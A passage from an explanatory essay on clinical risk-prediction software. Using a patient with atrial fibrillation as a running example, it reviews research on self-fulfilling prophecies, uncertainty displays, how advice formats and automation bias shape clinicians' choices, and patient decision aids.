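4. More of the group die.
5. The hospital checks the model and finds that the patients with poor predictions did indeed do badly.

The prediction matched past outcomes, and withholding treatment then caused later outcomes to match it, without anyone making a statistical mistake.

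Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in the same simplified setting as their result on calibration. A model divides patients into two groups, and doctors start treating only the group with the higher predicted probability. If that probability is of a good outcome, such as survival, and the treatment helps both groups, the model's discrimination stays the same or improves. This is true if doctors used to treat no one and the change helps the group that gains treatment, but also if they used to treat everyone and the change harms the group that loses it. The proof doesn't depend on the model's initial accuracy, so a model that performed well before launch can still cause this harm. In simulations, harmful prophecies also appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

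Clinicians give anticoagulants to patients with a high predicted risk of a bad outcome, which reverses the pattern. If the drug works, high-risk patients have fewer strokes, so their stroke rate moves closer to that of low-risk patients and the score's discrimination falls. But a fall doesn't prove that patients are better off. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, half with a 1% untreated risk of stroke and half with 4%. The drug prevents 60% of strokes, and both hospitals start giving it only to the high-risk half.

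| Hospital | Strokes a year before the score | Strokes a year after | c-statistic before | c-statistic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where no one took the drug | 25 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| B, where everyone took the drug | 10 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The c-statistic falls by the same amount at both hospitals, but hospital A has 12 fewer strokes and hospital B has three more. We can tell the two cases apart only if we know how each hospital treated patients before. Even then, whether a change is harmful depends on which outcomes we count. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would class the change at hospital B as harmful because their definition considers only the outcome that the model predicts. But if treatment causes one extra major bleed per 100 treated patients, hospital B also avoids about five major bleeds, which some patients would consider worth three more strokes.

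Checking calibration can reveal a harmful prophecy when measuring discrimination does not. In the radiotherapy example, half as many patients with fast-growing tumours survived as the model had predicted, a gap that anyone comparing the two figures would notice. But if the hospital responds by refitting the model to the new records, the model will predict the lower survival figure, and these patients will look even less suitable for radiotherapy.

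Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Comparing outcomes before and after launch helps, but other changes at the hospital may have caused any difference. They think the best test is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

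### Facts that don't reach the software

Even a score that gives the risk under each option can only use what is in the record. *Be Really Careful about That* reports interviews with 15 experienced doctors and nurses about scores that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. One described giving a patient intravenous fluid and wanting to check the blood pressure 15 and 30 minutes later, and doubted whether the score would "know those answers". Another asked, "How does it know what I did?" That question seems sensible, because a score calculated before the fluid went in can't reflect its effect, but the interviewers took it as a sign that some clinicians don't understand prediction models well.

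The interviews also show that facts in the record may mean little on their own. One clinician described a patient with a heart rate of 84, which looks normal but is a reason to worry if the patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has dropped from nine to six since the day before. The heart should then be beating faster to make up for the loss of blood.

The woman's doctor may know several things that aren't in the software, and each one affects a different part of the decision.

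| What the doctor knows | Why the software may miss it | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| She has been vomiting for three days and her kidneys may be working less well | The last blood test was a month ago | The risk of bleeding, if her kidneys clear the drug more slowly |
| She has become frail and has fallen twice | No one has entered the falls as a diagnosis | The risk of a serious bleed after another fall |
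| She lives alone | The detail is in a social worker's letter | How dangerous a bleed would be if no one is there to call for help |
| She forgets tablets and sometimes takes two to catch up | The record shows prescriptions, not what she swallows | The benefit of the drug, and also its harm |
| She refused an anticoagulant two years ago | Her reasons are in a free-text note | What the doctor should ask about her preferences |

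None of these facts automatically rules out the drug. Her falls might lead the doctor to offer physiotherapy, and a weekly pill box might stop her missing tablets. Her earlier refusal might have been based on a misunderstanding, or she may have changed her mind. But a doctor who reads only "stroke risk 3%, high" is not prompted to look into any of this.

In *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, dermatologists Sengupta and Panda (2026) argue that more computing power won't fill such gaps. A patient notices some of what is wrong, the doctor draws inferences from the patient's description, and only part of that goes into the record. Errors can enter at every step. If they are larger than the difference between two options, a small change in the data can reverse the recommendation. Sengupta and Panda would rather have software rule out clearly bad options and choose one that holds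 up across a range of plausible estimates.

Their argument is strongest when the errors are large. A small error near the woman's threshold does her very little harm, but if her true risk could be anywhere between 0.5% and 8%, the software might recommend a much worse option without indicating any uncertainty.

### Patients who are unlike the training data

The size of the error depends partly on how many similar patients the researchers had data on. If 30 of 1,000 patients like the woman had a stroke, the estimate is 3%, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 4%. If three of 100 did, the estimate is still 3%, but the interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A screen that shows only "3%" looks the same in both cases.

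A patient may also differ from everyone in the training data. Suppose the woman has a rare clotting disorder, or comes from a country where strokes are more common for reasons that the formula doesn't include. The software will still multiply her age and diagnoses by the usual weights and produce a number. The usual interval is calculated as if the formula were right for people like her, so it can be narrow and still miss her true risk. Her doctor should be less certain than the interval suggests. A hospital can reduce this doubt by checking the score against its own patients' records, but it may have too few records for rare conditions.

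The formula is another source of doubt. Gray, Page and colleagues point out in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that researchers could fit many different models to the same data, for example by cleaning it differently or picking another algorithm. Two equally reasonable choices can give the same patient quite different estimates, and almost none of the systems the paper reviewed took this into account.

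### Showing uncertainty on the screen

Gray and colleagues examined 130 papers on systems that clinicians were using, had tested in practice or could access publicly. Sixty-eight systems showed a probability, such as 70%, with no other sign of uncertainty. About six used natural frequencies, which are counts such as "10 out of 100", and about six gave an interval.

Many systems also sorted patients into categories such as low and high risk. Only 35 papers explained how the developers chose the cut-off points, and 17 of those used arbitrary ones. One system labelled every probability below 50% as low risk.

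Even the meaning of a probability can be unclear. Gray and colleagues entered an invented patient's details into a tool for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and got a result of about 31%. This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep. A doctor might respond differently to each meaning.

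The main alternatives to a bare percentage provide different information.

| Format | What the woman's doctor might see | What it adds | What it can obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 3% (2% to 4%) | How precise the estimate is | Doubt about whether the formula suits her |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 similar patients who take no anticoagulant, 3 have a stroke within a year | Who the figure describes, under what treatment and over what period | How precise the estimate is |
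| Trend | 2% last year, 3% now | Whether her risk is rising | Whether her health changed or someone entered an old diagnosis |
| No estimate | Too few similar patients to estimate her risk | A warning that the data can't support a number | Whether her risk is likely to be high or low |

An interval is most useful alongside the patient's own threshold. The woman's threshold was 3.3%, which falls inside the interval of 2% to 4%, so a more precise estimate could change her decision. The man who dreads a stroke had a threshold of 0.56%. The whole interval is above that, so he can take the drug without needing a more precise estimate.

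There is less evidence on whether clinicians understand these formats. Gray and colleagues favour natural frequencies, citing research that people find them more intuitive than percentages. But they caution that a count out of 100 similar patients draws attention to the average, when the doctor has to decide about one person. They think the best format depends partly on how comfortable the reader is with numbers, and they call for more research.

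In the interviews about deterioration scores, clinicians wanted to see whether a score was rising or falling. One said they would give less attention to a high score that was falling than to one that was getting worse. Some wanted the display to grey out old test results. The clinicians didn't like "comet graphs", which used colour and shape to show how much a measurement had varied and how old the readings were. However, clinicians can misread a display they prefer. One participant suspected that most colleagues' opinions on design were "not based in data or good reason" and wanted studies of how displays affect patients.

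Messages that give no risk estimate have had even less testing. Only one of the 130 papers tested whether an explicit "unsure" result reduced the number of cases that the model missed. That test measures the model's accuracy but doesn't show what a busy doctor would do after seeing the word. Some might examine the patient more carefully, while others might take the lack of a warning as reassurance. A hospital that uses such a message should state on the same screen that "unsure" doesn't mean the risk is low, and list what the doctor could check next.

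## Does the way advice is shown change what clinicians choose?

The same model could turn the woman's 3% risk into an instruction for her doctor ("start an anticoagulant"), a flag ("high risk of stroke") or a list of possible treatments. To find out whether the difference matters, researchers mostly use vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients. They give many clinicians the same vignette and change only the advice. Because no real patient is at risk, they can also give deliberately bad advice and see who follows it. Three randomised experiments of this kind compared ways of giving advice, and their results seem to conflict at first.

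### Recommendations and flags

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant had to send him either medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if he might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

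One group got no advice, and the other four got suggestions from a language model. The model was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest police help for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create this bias. Two of the four groups saw prescriptive output, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw descriptive output, which flagged the call for risk of violence when the prescriptive version would have recommended the police and otherwise showed no flag.

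Without advice, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men than for the others. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. At an odds ratio of 1.54, clinicians who called the police for 30% of white men would do so for about 40% of African-American men. The non-experts' odds ratios were similar, at 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical training did little to reduce the effect of the biased recommendations. With biased flags, the clinicians' odds ratios were 1.12 for African-American men and 0.79 for Muslim men, and neither differed significantly from 1, the ratio that means no difference between groups.

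The interval around that 1.12 runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes 1.54, so these figures alone don't prove that flags are safer than recommendations. How often clinicians followed the model's advice is stronger evidence. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied their odds of calling by 2.82, while a biased flag had no clear effect (odds ratio 0.87), and the intervals around these two estimates don't overlap.

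Flags also had less influence than recommendations when the model was unbiased. A recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling them by 2.74, while a flag multiplied those odds by 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased model's flags because it suggested calling the police implausibly often. If they are right, flags might protect less against a subtler bias.

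The researchers liken their flags to risk scores. The comparison seems fair for a doctor who is new to a score. But doctors can learn to read a category such as "high" as an instruction, and participants who saw eight calls had little time to form that habit.

### One alternative or several

A system can also leave room for choice by listing several treatments. A study has failed to reproduce the best-known experiment on such lists, which suggested that adding options makes physicians less likely to change the current plan. In that 1995 experiment, Redelmeier and Shafir found that 47% of physicians chose an alternative to the current plan when offered one, but only 28% did when offered two. They attributed the drop to status-quo bias, in which a harder choice makes people stick with what they have, and concluded that decision support should keep lists short.

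In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested this again with 402 US primary care physicians. In one case, updated from the original, the plan was to refer a patient with hip osteoarthritis to a surgeon, and the alternative was to refer the patient and also try a new anti-inflammatory drug. In the other case, a patient with back pain asked for three more days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician started the order, an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. The control group saw one anti-inflammatory drug in each case. The other group saw two in the hip case and two, three or four in the back pain case.

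Physicians who saw several alternatives chose one in 62.1% of decisions, compared with 44.0% in the control group (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). The difference was larger in the back pain case (56.4% compared with 30.5%) than in the hip case (67.8% compared with 57.5%). Showing more than two alternatives made no further difference. In the back pain case, 55.2% of physicians chose an alternative when they saw two, 58.8% when they saw three and 55.2% when they saw four.

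The physicians' choices don't fit the pattern that careless clicking would produce. Someone who clicked at random would choose an alternative 50% of the time with one on the list, and 67%, 75% and 80% of the time with two, three and four. The analysis also excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks. Altinger and colleagues think physicians may have mentally sorted the list into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and taken the larger group as a hint about what to prescribe. They cite an earlier experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, in which changing only the layout had a similar effect. Doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment when the aggressive treatments were grouped on one line and each preferred treatment had its own line.

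In the back pain case, the physician had already chosen the opioid and the alert recommended something else, so the longer list made physicians more likely to follow the software's advice. These results therefore don't show that a longer list makes it easier to depart from that advice. Suppose the woman's doctor has decided against an anticoagulant, and the screen responds by listing three. Judging by this trial, the doctor may be more likely to prescribe an anticoagulant than if the screen had listed only one. A list helps clinicians depart from the software's advice only if it includes treatments the software does not recommend.

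### Weak advice in difficult cases

Participants in both experiments chose from a few options. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that finds the 100 most similar past patients and recommends the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths among them.

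The researchers first checked the model against the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that, overall, following its advice would have led to better outcomes than the clinicians' actual decisions. This advantage disappeared in some of the complex cases where doctors were most likely to want help, such as those where the plausible treatments differed greatly.

The experiment used six such cases, adapted from real patients. The 228 critical care physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from for each patient. A panel of five specialists, who had not seen the model's advice, had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers called a choice optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each physician received one type of advice and decided one case without any.

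| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |

Only the difference between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid was statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). The recommended treatment's nine-point lead over no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and so could its lead over the options to consider (p = 0.14). Even the significant difference was weaker in the preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings (odds ratio 1.46, p = 0.049). The experiment therefore doesn't show that a recommendation is better than no advice, but it is evidence against the idea that less directive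 advice is always safer.

Physicians who saw the recommended treatment did far better than the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following it. To find out how, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid of fluids and vasopressors and compared the position of each choice with that of the recommendation. Physicians chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions made with advice and 8.0% of those made without it. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, which suggests that some physicians relied on the software too much.

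The difference was in how often physicians chose a treatment in a square next to the recommended one. They did so less often with good advice than without advice (21.3% compared with 48.7%) and more often with poor advice (38.8% compared with 25.5%), although that increase wasn't significant on its own. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

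In one case, the patient was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection. With the recommendation, the share of physicians who would give her a vasopressor only if she didn't respond to fluid rose by 24 percentage points. The software could not have recommended this plan, because its model didn't include conditional treatments. The physicians had apparently used the advice as a starting point and improved on it. But the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so the finding is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a settled conclusion.

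Physicians who were shown options to consider were more likely to choose the listed treatments, whether these were good or poor. When the software wrongly told physicians to avoid a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three participants said they would rather be told what to do than what not to do.

### How clinicians negotiate with advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians explain their decisions aloud while using an earlier sepsis model. Some clinicians ignored its recommendations in every case, and some accepted at least part of every recommendation. Others either accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, following some parts of a recommendation and changing, rejecting or delaying others. A log that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would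 leave out much of this behavior.

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complex patients. The doctors often adapted the timing of a treatment. When the software favoured a second vasopressor for one patient, many agreed she might need it eventually but first wanted to see whether fluids worked.

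Disagreeing with the software could also sharpen a doctor's reasoning. For a woman with liver disease, the software favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors. One doctor objected, looked for reasons she needed a vasopressor, and arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by the liver disease, which supported the doctor's plan.

Just mentioning a treatment also made a difference. Of 19 doctors whose screens mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid, 12 considered them for one patient, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors without software considered them. The numbers are small, but listing other options may be a simple way to support clinicians who want to depart from a recommendation. For example, the woman's doctor may be more likely to consider "no drug, review in six months" if it appears among the options.

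Information about other doctors' choices could have the opposite effect. One participant planned to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that almost nobody had done this for similar patients, and began looking for another plan. Reconsidering is useful when the first plan is a mistake, but the records don't necessarily show why other doctors chose as they did. A display showing that 95% of similar patients took an anticoagulant would make the woman's refusal look like an error, even if none of those patients shared her fear of bleeding.

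### Why the experiments point in different directions

It is tempting to read the experiments as votes for or against directive advice. They differed in too many ways for that.

| | Adam and colleagues | Altinger and colleagues | Sivaraman and colleagues (sepsis experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options for each case | 2 | 2 to 5 | 14 to 16 |
| Quality of the advice | Biased by race and religion in some groups | Appropriate | Often poor |
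| Difference between the suggested options | One suggestion at a time | Interchangeable drugs | Sometimes opposite treatments |
| Measure | Whether decisions varied with race or religion | How often physicians chose an alternative to the current plan | How often physicians chose the panel's top-rated treatment |

In the hotline experiment, a participant who distrusted a recommendation to call the police could only ignore it, because there was no option between the police and medical help. A doctor treating sepsis can give a little more fluid than the software recommends, or wait an hour before adding a drug. A poor recommendation did limited damage in the sepsis experiment partly because a better treatment was often one step away from the recommended one. The choice between taking an anticoagulant and taking nothing is more like the hotline decision, although the woman's doctor could still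 treat her for three months and then review the plan.

The faults in the advice also differed. A biased recommendation pushes decisions about a whole group of people in the same direction, so clinicians who follow it even some of the time will treat that group worse. The sepsis experiment was not designed to measure this kind of pattern. Its advice was weak in particular cases but still gave physicians something useful to react to.

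Less directive advice also took different forms in the two experiments. The flags in the hotline experiment described a risk without naming an action. All three formats in the sepsis experiment named treatments, including the format that listed treatments to avoid. The sepsis results don't contradict the finding on descriptive output, because no physician in that experiment received purely descriptive advice.

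A simpler explanation for the contrast between the two kinds of list is how interchangeable their options were. Altinger and colleagues chose drugs with similar benefits, risks and dosing, so a physician who had decided on an anti-inflammatory could pick any of them. In the sepsis experiment, the options sometimes conflicted, and one participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A list of two anticoagulants would be like the list in Altinger's study, while a list containing an anticoagulant, a heart device and no treatment would be like the one in the sepsis experiment.

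The experiments also differed in what they measured. Adam and colleagues checked whether clinicians treated people equally, but not whether the police were the right choice for a particular call. Altinger and colleagues designed their cases so that both the current plan and the alternatives were reasonable. Only the sepsis researchers scored the quality of each choice. A format could make decisions fairer but less accurate, and none of these experiments would have detected both effects.

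None of these studies tested departures from the advice made because of a patient's values. Altinger and colleagues deliberately used interchangeable drugs to keep preferences out of the results. In one sepsis case, a man with advanced pancreatic cancer didn't want resuscitation or a breathing tube, but otherwise wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home to his family. Every physician who saw the case read the same wishes, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any format made physicians more responsive to them. Three participants said they wanted the software to consider goals other than survival.

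A direct test would use two patients with the same score and different priorities, such as the woman who dreads a bleed and the man who dreads a stroke. The best format would lead the most doctors to prescribe the drug for him and withhold it from her. On the measures used so far, a format that led doctors to prescribe it for both could look like a success.

### When the software is wrong

Other experiments kept the format the same and measured what happens when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when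 it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the software was simulated.

The same thing can happen with the diagnosis on which the woman's treatment depends, so a doctor may discuss the 3% with a patient whose diagnosis nobody checked. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs, including anticoagulants.

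Training in how AI works doesn't seem to stop faulty advice from misleading physicians. In a 2026 *NEJM AI* trial, Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model to physicians who had this training, and put deliberate errors into some of the advice. Physicians who received the faulty advice reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no added errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study of diagnostic software, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. They tended to feel more confident when using the software, but their confidence wasn't related to whether the software was right.

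Clinicians can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The software read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them, yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average when they used it. Rajpurkar called this automation neglect. He proposed showing advice only when the clinician is unsure, and having the software alone read the cases where its confidence is high. That would make sense for spotting a shadow on an X-ray but not for the woman's decision, because even a confident estimate of her stroke risk does not establish which risk she would rather take.

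There is less evidence of automation bias from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a language model used when patients moved from primary care to a specialist. The researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output, which seems too strong. Similar notes make wholesale copying unlikely, but doctors could still accept a few wrong suggestions without changing the overall pattern.

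### Advice before or after the clinician's own plan

If people rely on advice because it saves them from working out an answer, a system could withhold its advice until they have one. In the 1980s, Perry Miller of Yale built a program called ATTENDING on this principle. An anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and a proposed anaesthetic plan. The program replied with a prose critique that discussed the risks and benefits of the plan and of alternatives.

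A similar program for the woman with atrial fibrillation would start with her doctor's plan, which is to give no anticoagulant because she fears a bleed more than a stroke, and to review the decision in six months. It might then report that among 100 patients like her, the drug would prevent 1.8 strokes and cause one major bleed a year, so her choice makes sense if she considers a major bleed at least 1.8 times as bad as a stroke. The doctor would get the same facts behind the hospital's recommendation, but presented as a check on the reasons for the plan.

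Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of it in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants had to either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with a simple explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The participants were members of the public choosing ingredients for healthier meals, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a tired doctor would respond to a forced delay.

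Withholding a recommendation isn't enough to make people question their own plans. In the sepsis experiment, the researchers hoped that a list of options to avoid would do this, but physicians who saw a single recommended treatment were more likely to report second-guessing themselves. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 physicians (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025; published in a journal in 2026). They built a version of GPT-4 that was meant to diagnose a written case independently, compare its answer with the physician's, and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. Some physicians used it from the start. Others first answered on their own, with access to ordinary references, then received its critique and could revise their answers.

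Physicians who started with the AI scored 85% on average. Those who first worked alone scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after. The three-point difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). After the second group saw the AI's critique, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of that gain might have come from simply looking at the case again.

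This result is evidence against always having clinicians decide first. It probably arose because the AI scored 87% by itself, so a physician who gave its advice more weight would usually benefit. In the mammogram study, where the suggestions were wrong on purpose, giving them more weight was harmful. Which order is better therefore depends partly on how often the software is right and whether clinicians can tell when it is wrong. For a preference-sensitive decision, the software also lacks information about what the patient wants, which is another reason to let the doctor and patient decide first.

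In the same trial, Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the physicians pasted in both together. Judging from the transcripts, the answer seems to have influenced the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent. This is a weakness in software that critiques doctors' decisions, because a critique biased towards the doctor's opinion is least useful when the doctor is wrong. A safer design would give the model the case alone, store its assessment, and only then show it the doctor's plan.

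### Do explanations help clinicians reject bad advice?

Designers often try to counter automation bias by adding explanations to the software's recommendations, so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. In the 2023 study of 24 intensive care clinicians, explanations made participants more confident in their decisions and improved their opinion of the software, but didn't appear to change how often they agreed with its recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in a model even when that trust was unwarranted. A wrong recommendation can come with a plausible explanation, and a busy clinician may assume the recommendation is sound because it has one.

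Research on which explanations work best is inconsistent. The 2026 think-aloud study discusses two experiments with apparently opposite results. In one, people made better decisions when the software showed them similar examples. In the other, which used chest X-rays, highlighting the features behind the answer worked better. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that the examples in the first experiment also showed whether the AI had been right, while the highlighting in the second directed readers to the relevant part of the image. The benefit may have come from this extra information rather than from the type of explanation.

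Their own observations support this. One display listed how a patient was typical of similar patients and how she was unusual. The typical features had no visible influence on anyone. The unusual features listed for a 64-year-old woman included a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, but according to her case notes a recent scan had found no significant valve problem. Four of the five doctors who saw this display investigated the contradiction, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the software would have advised. None of the six doctors who saw the case without software gave her more than a litre.

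The study included only five doctors and didn't score their decisions, so it can't settle the question. But the difference between the two lists makes sense, because a doctor can check whether a patient still has heart valve disease but can't easily check a statement that the model gave great weight to her age. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, a list of the factors behind her 3% might only make the recommendation more convincing. A note that the software used a month-old kidney test and has no record of any falls would give her doctor two things to check before signing the order.

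## How can a system take account of what the patient wants?

The experiments on displays used written descriptions of patients, so clinicians could only guess what each patient would have chosen. Clinicians can ask a real patient questions, and there are at least four ways to bring her answers into the decision, shown here for the woman with atrial fibrillation.

| Design | What her doctor's screen might show | How her preferences come in |
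|---|---|---|
| Outcomes under every option | Of 1,000 patients like her, 30 have a stroke in a year without the drug and 12 with it; 10 have a major bleed without it and 20 with it | She and her doctor weigh the figures themselves |
| Decision aid | The same figures in plain words and pictures, followed by a list of choices | She ticks a choice, or asks the doctor to choose |
| Adjustable weights | A ranked list of treatments and a slider for how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke | Moving the slider changes the ranking |
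| Conversation prompt | "Stroke risk 3% a year. Ask what she most wants to avoid." | The doctor asks before either of them looks at treatments |

### Outcomes under every option

PREDICT Breast is a public website for women who have had surgery for early breast cancer, and for their doctors. The user enters facts about the patient and the tumour, then switches treatments such as chemotherapy and hormone therapy on and off. According to *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, the current model estimates survival at 5, 10 and 15 years and how much each treatment would add to it. The website doesn't tell the user which treatment to pick.

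The first version of Predict was easy to misread. In *Redevelopment of the Predict*, Farmer, Pearson and colleagues (2021) asked 50 members of the public to read survival figures off its stacked bar chart. For women who had no further treatment, 92% of participants gave the right figure, but only 58% did for hormone therapy and 46% for hormone therapy with chemotherapy. The most common mistake was reporting the extra survival from a treatment as total survival, though some people may have misunderstood the question rather than the chart.

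The redesigned site offers results in five formats (a table, a survival curve, a bar chart, a written summary and a grid of icons), which all update as soon as the user changes a treatment. It also shows how many women would survive if none died of breast cancer. If 60 of 100 women would be alive after ten years without further treatment, and 70 would be alive if none died of breast cancer, no treatment can save more than 10. A drug that saves 5 achieves half of the possible benefit, which is hard to tell from "5%" alone.

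The 2021 site gave no figures for side effects because little quantitative data existed. Patients and members of the public wanted them, and some said they might refuse a treatment with a small benefit if its side effects were bad enough. The site also left out deaths caused by the treatments, a risk that can outweigh the benefit for some patients. A screen that shows only benefits favours treatment even if it makes no recommendation. The woman with atrial fibrillation would have the same problem with a display that counted strokes but left out bleeds.

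A hospital can also make a descriptive display prescriptive again by attaching treatment thresholds to it. *Immunohistochemical Breast Cancer Profiling Among Iraqi Women* gives the rule that the Cambridge Breast Unit applies to ten-year survival figures. If chemotherapy adds less than 3 percentage points, the unit doesn't recommend it; between 3 and 5 points, doctors discuss it as an option; above 5, they recommend it. The rule does use benefit rather than risk, and the middle band leaves room for the patient's preference. But a patient outside that band may disagree with the recommendation. She may want chemotherapy even for a gain of 2.5 points, or dread it too much to want it for a gain of 6.

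### A decision aid used with the patient

A patient decision aid shows the patient the options and their likely results. One of the best-tested is Chest Pain Choice, for people who come to an emergency department with chest pain and whose first tests are negative. Doctors often admit these patients for a stress test, which examines blood flow to the heart during exertion, because they fear missing a heart attack. *The chest pain choice decision aid* (2012), an earlier trial with 204 patients, says it is unlikely that patients' preferences were driving all this testing.

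The aid is a single sheet with four parts. The first three explain that the first tests found no heart attack, describe the stress test, and give the patient's own risk. For example, of every 100 people like her, three had a heart attack or "pre-heart attack" within 45 days and 97 did not. The last part lists four choices: have the stress test now, see a heart doctor within 24 to 72 hours, arrange to see her own doctor, or, if she would rather not decide, let the emergency doctor do so.

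Hess, Hollander and colleagues tested the aid in six US emergency departments (*Shared decision making in patients with low risk chest pain*, 2016). They randomly assigned 898 patients whom clinicians were considering for admission. Clinicians talked through the sheet with 451 of them and had the usual conversation with the other 447.

| | Decision aid | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly, out of 8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
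| Patients who knew their own risk to within 10% | 65.0% | 18.1% |
| Patient involvement, scored from recordings, out of 100 | 18.3 | 7.9 |
| Patients admitted for cardiac testing | 37.3% | 52.1% |
| Patients who had a stress test within 30 days | 38.1% | 45.6% |
| Average length of the discussion | 4.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

The decision aid clearly improved patients' knowledge, which was the trial's main outcome. The evidence on safety is weaker. Only one patient had a serious cardiac event after leaving hospital. That patient was in the decision aid group but had chosen admission and had a negative test, so the monitoring board judged the event unrelated to the aid. Hess and colleagues conclude that the aid reduced admissions safely, but the trial had only a 78% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in serious events, many times the rate that occurred. The American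 College of Cardiology's *Chest Pain Choice* (2016), a summary of the results, notes that the trial was too small to study clinical differences.

The trial also didn't measure whether patients got the care that suited their preferences. People who learned that their risk was about 3% may have preferred to go home, but the sheet may also have steered them. It lists a higher cost of care and a longer stay as possible drawbacks of an immediate test, and lists no drawbacks for the other choices. A patient willing to pay for the reassurance of a night in the hospital should still choose the test, and a lower admission rate doesn't show whether she did.

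Other trials have had similar results. *Interventions to Facilitate Shared Decision-Making Using Decision Aids*, a meta-analysis of ten trials in coronary heart disease, found that decision aids improved patients' knowledge, satisfaction and participation and reduced their uncertainty about the choice, but had no significant effect on trust.

### Weights that re-rank the options

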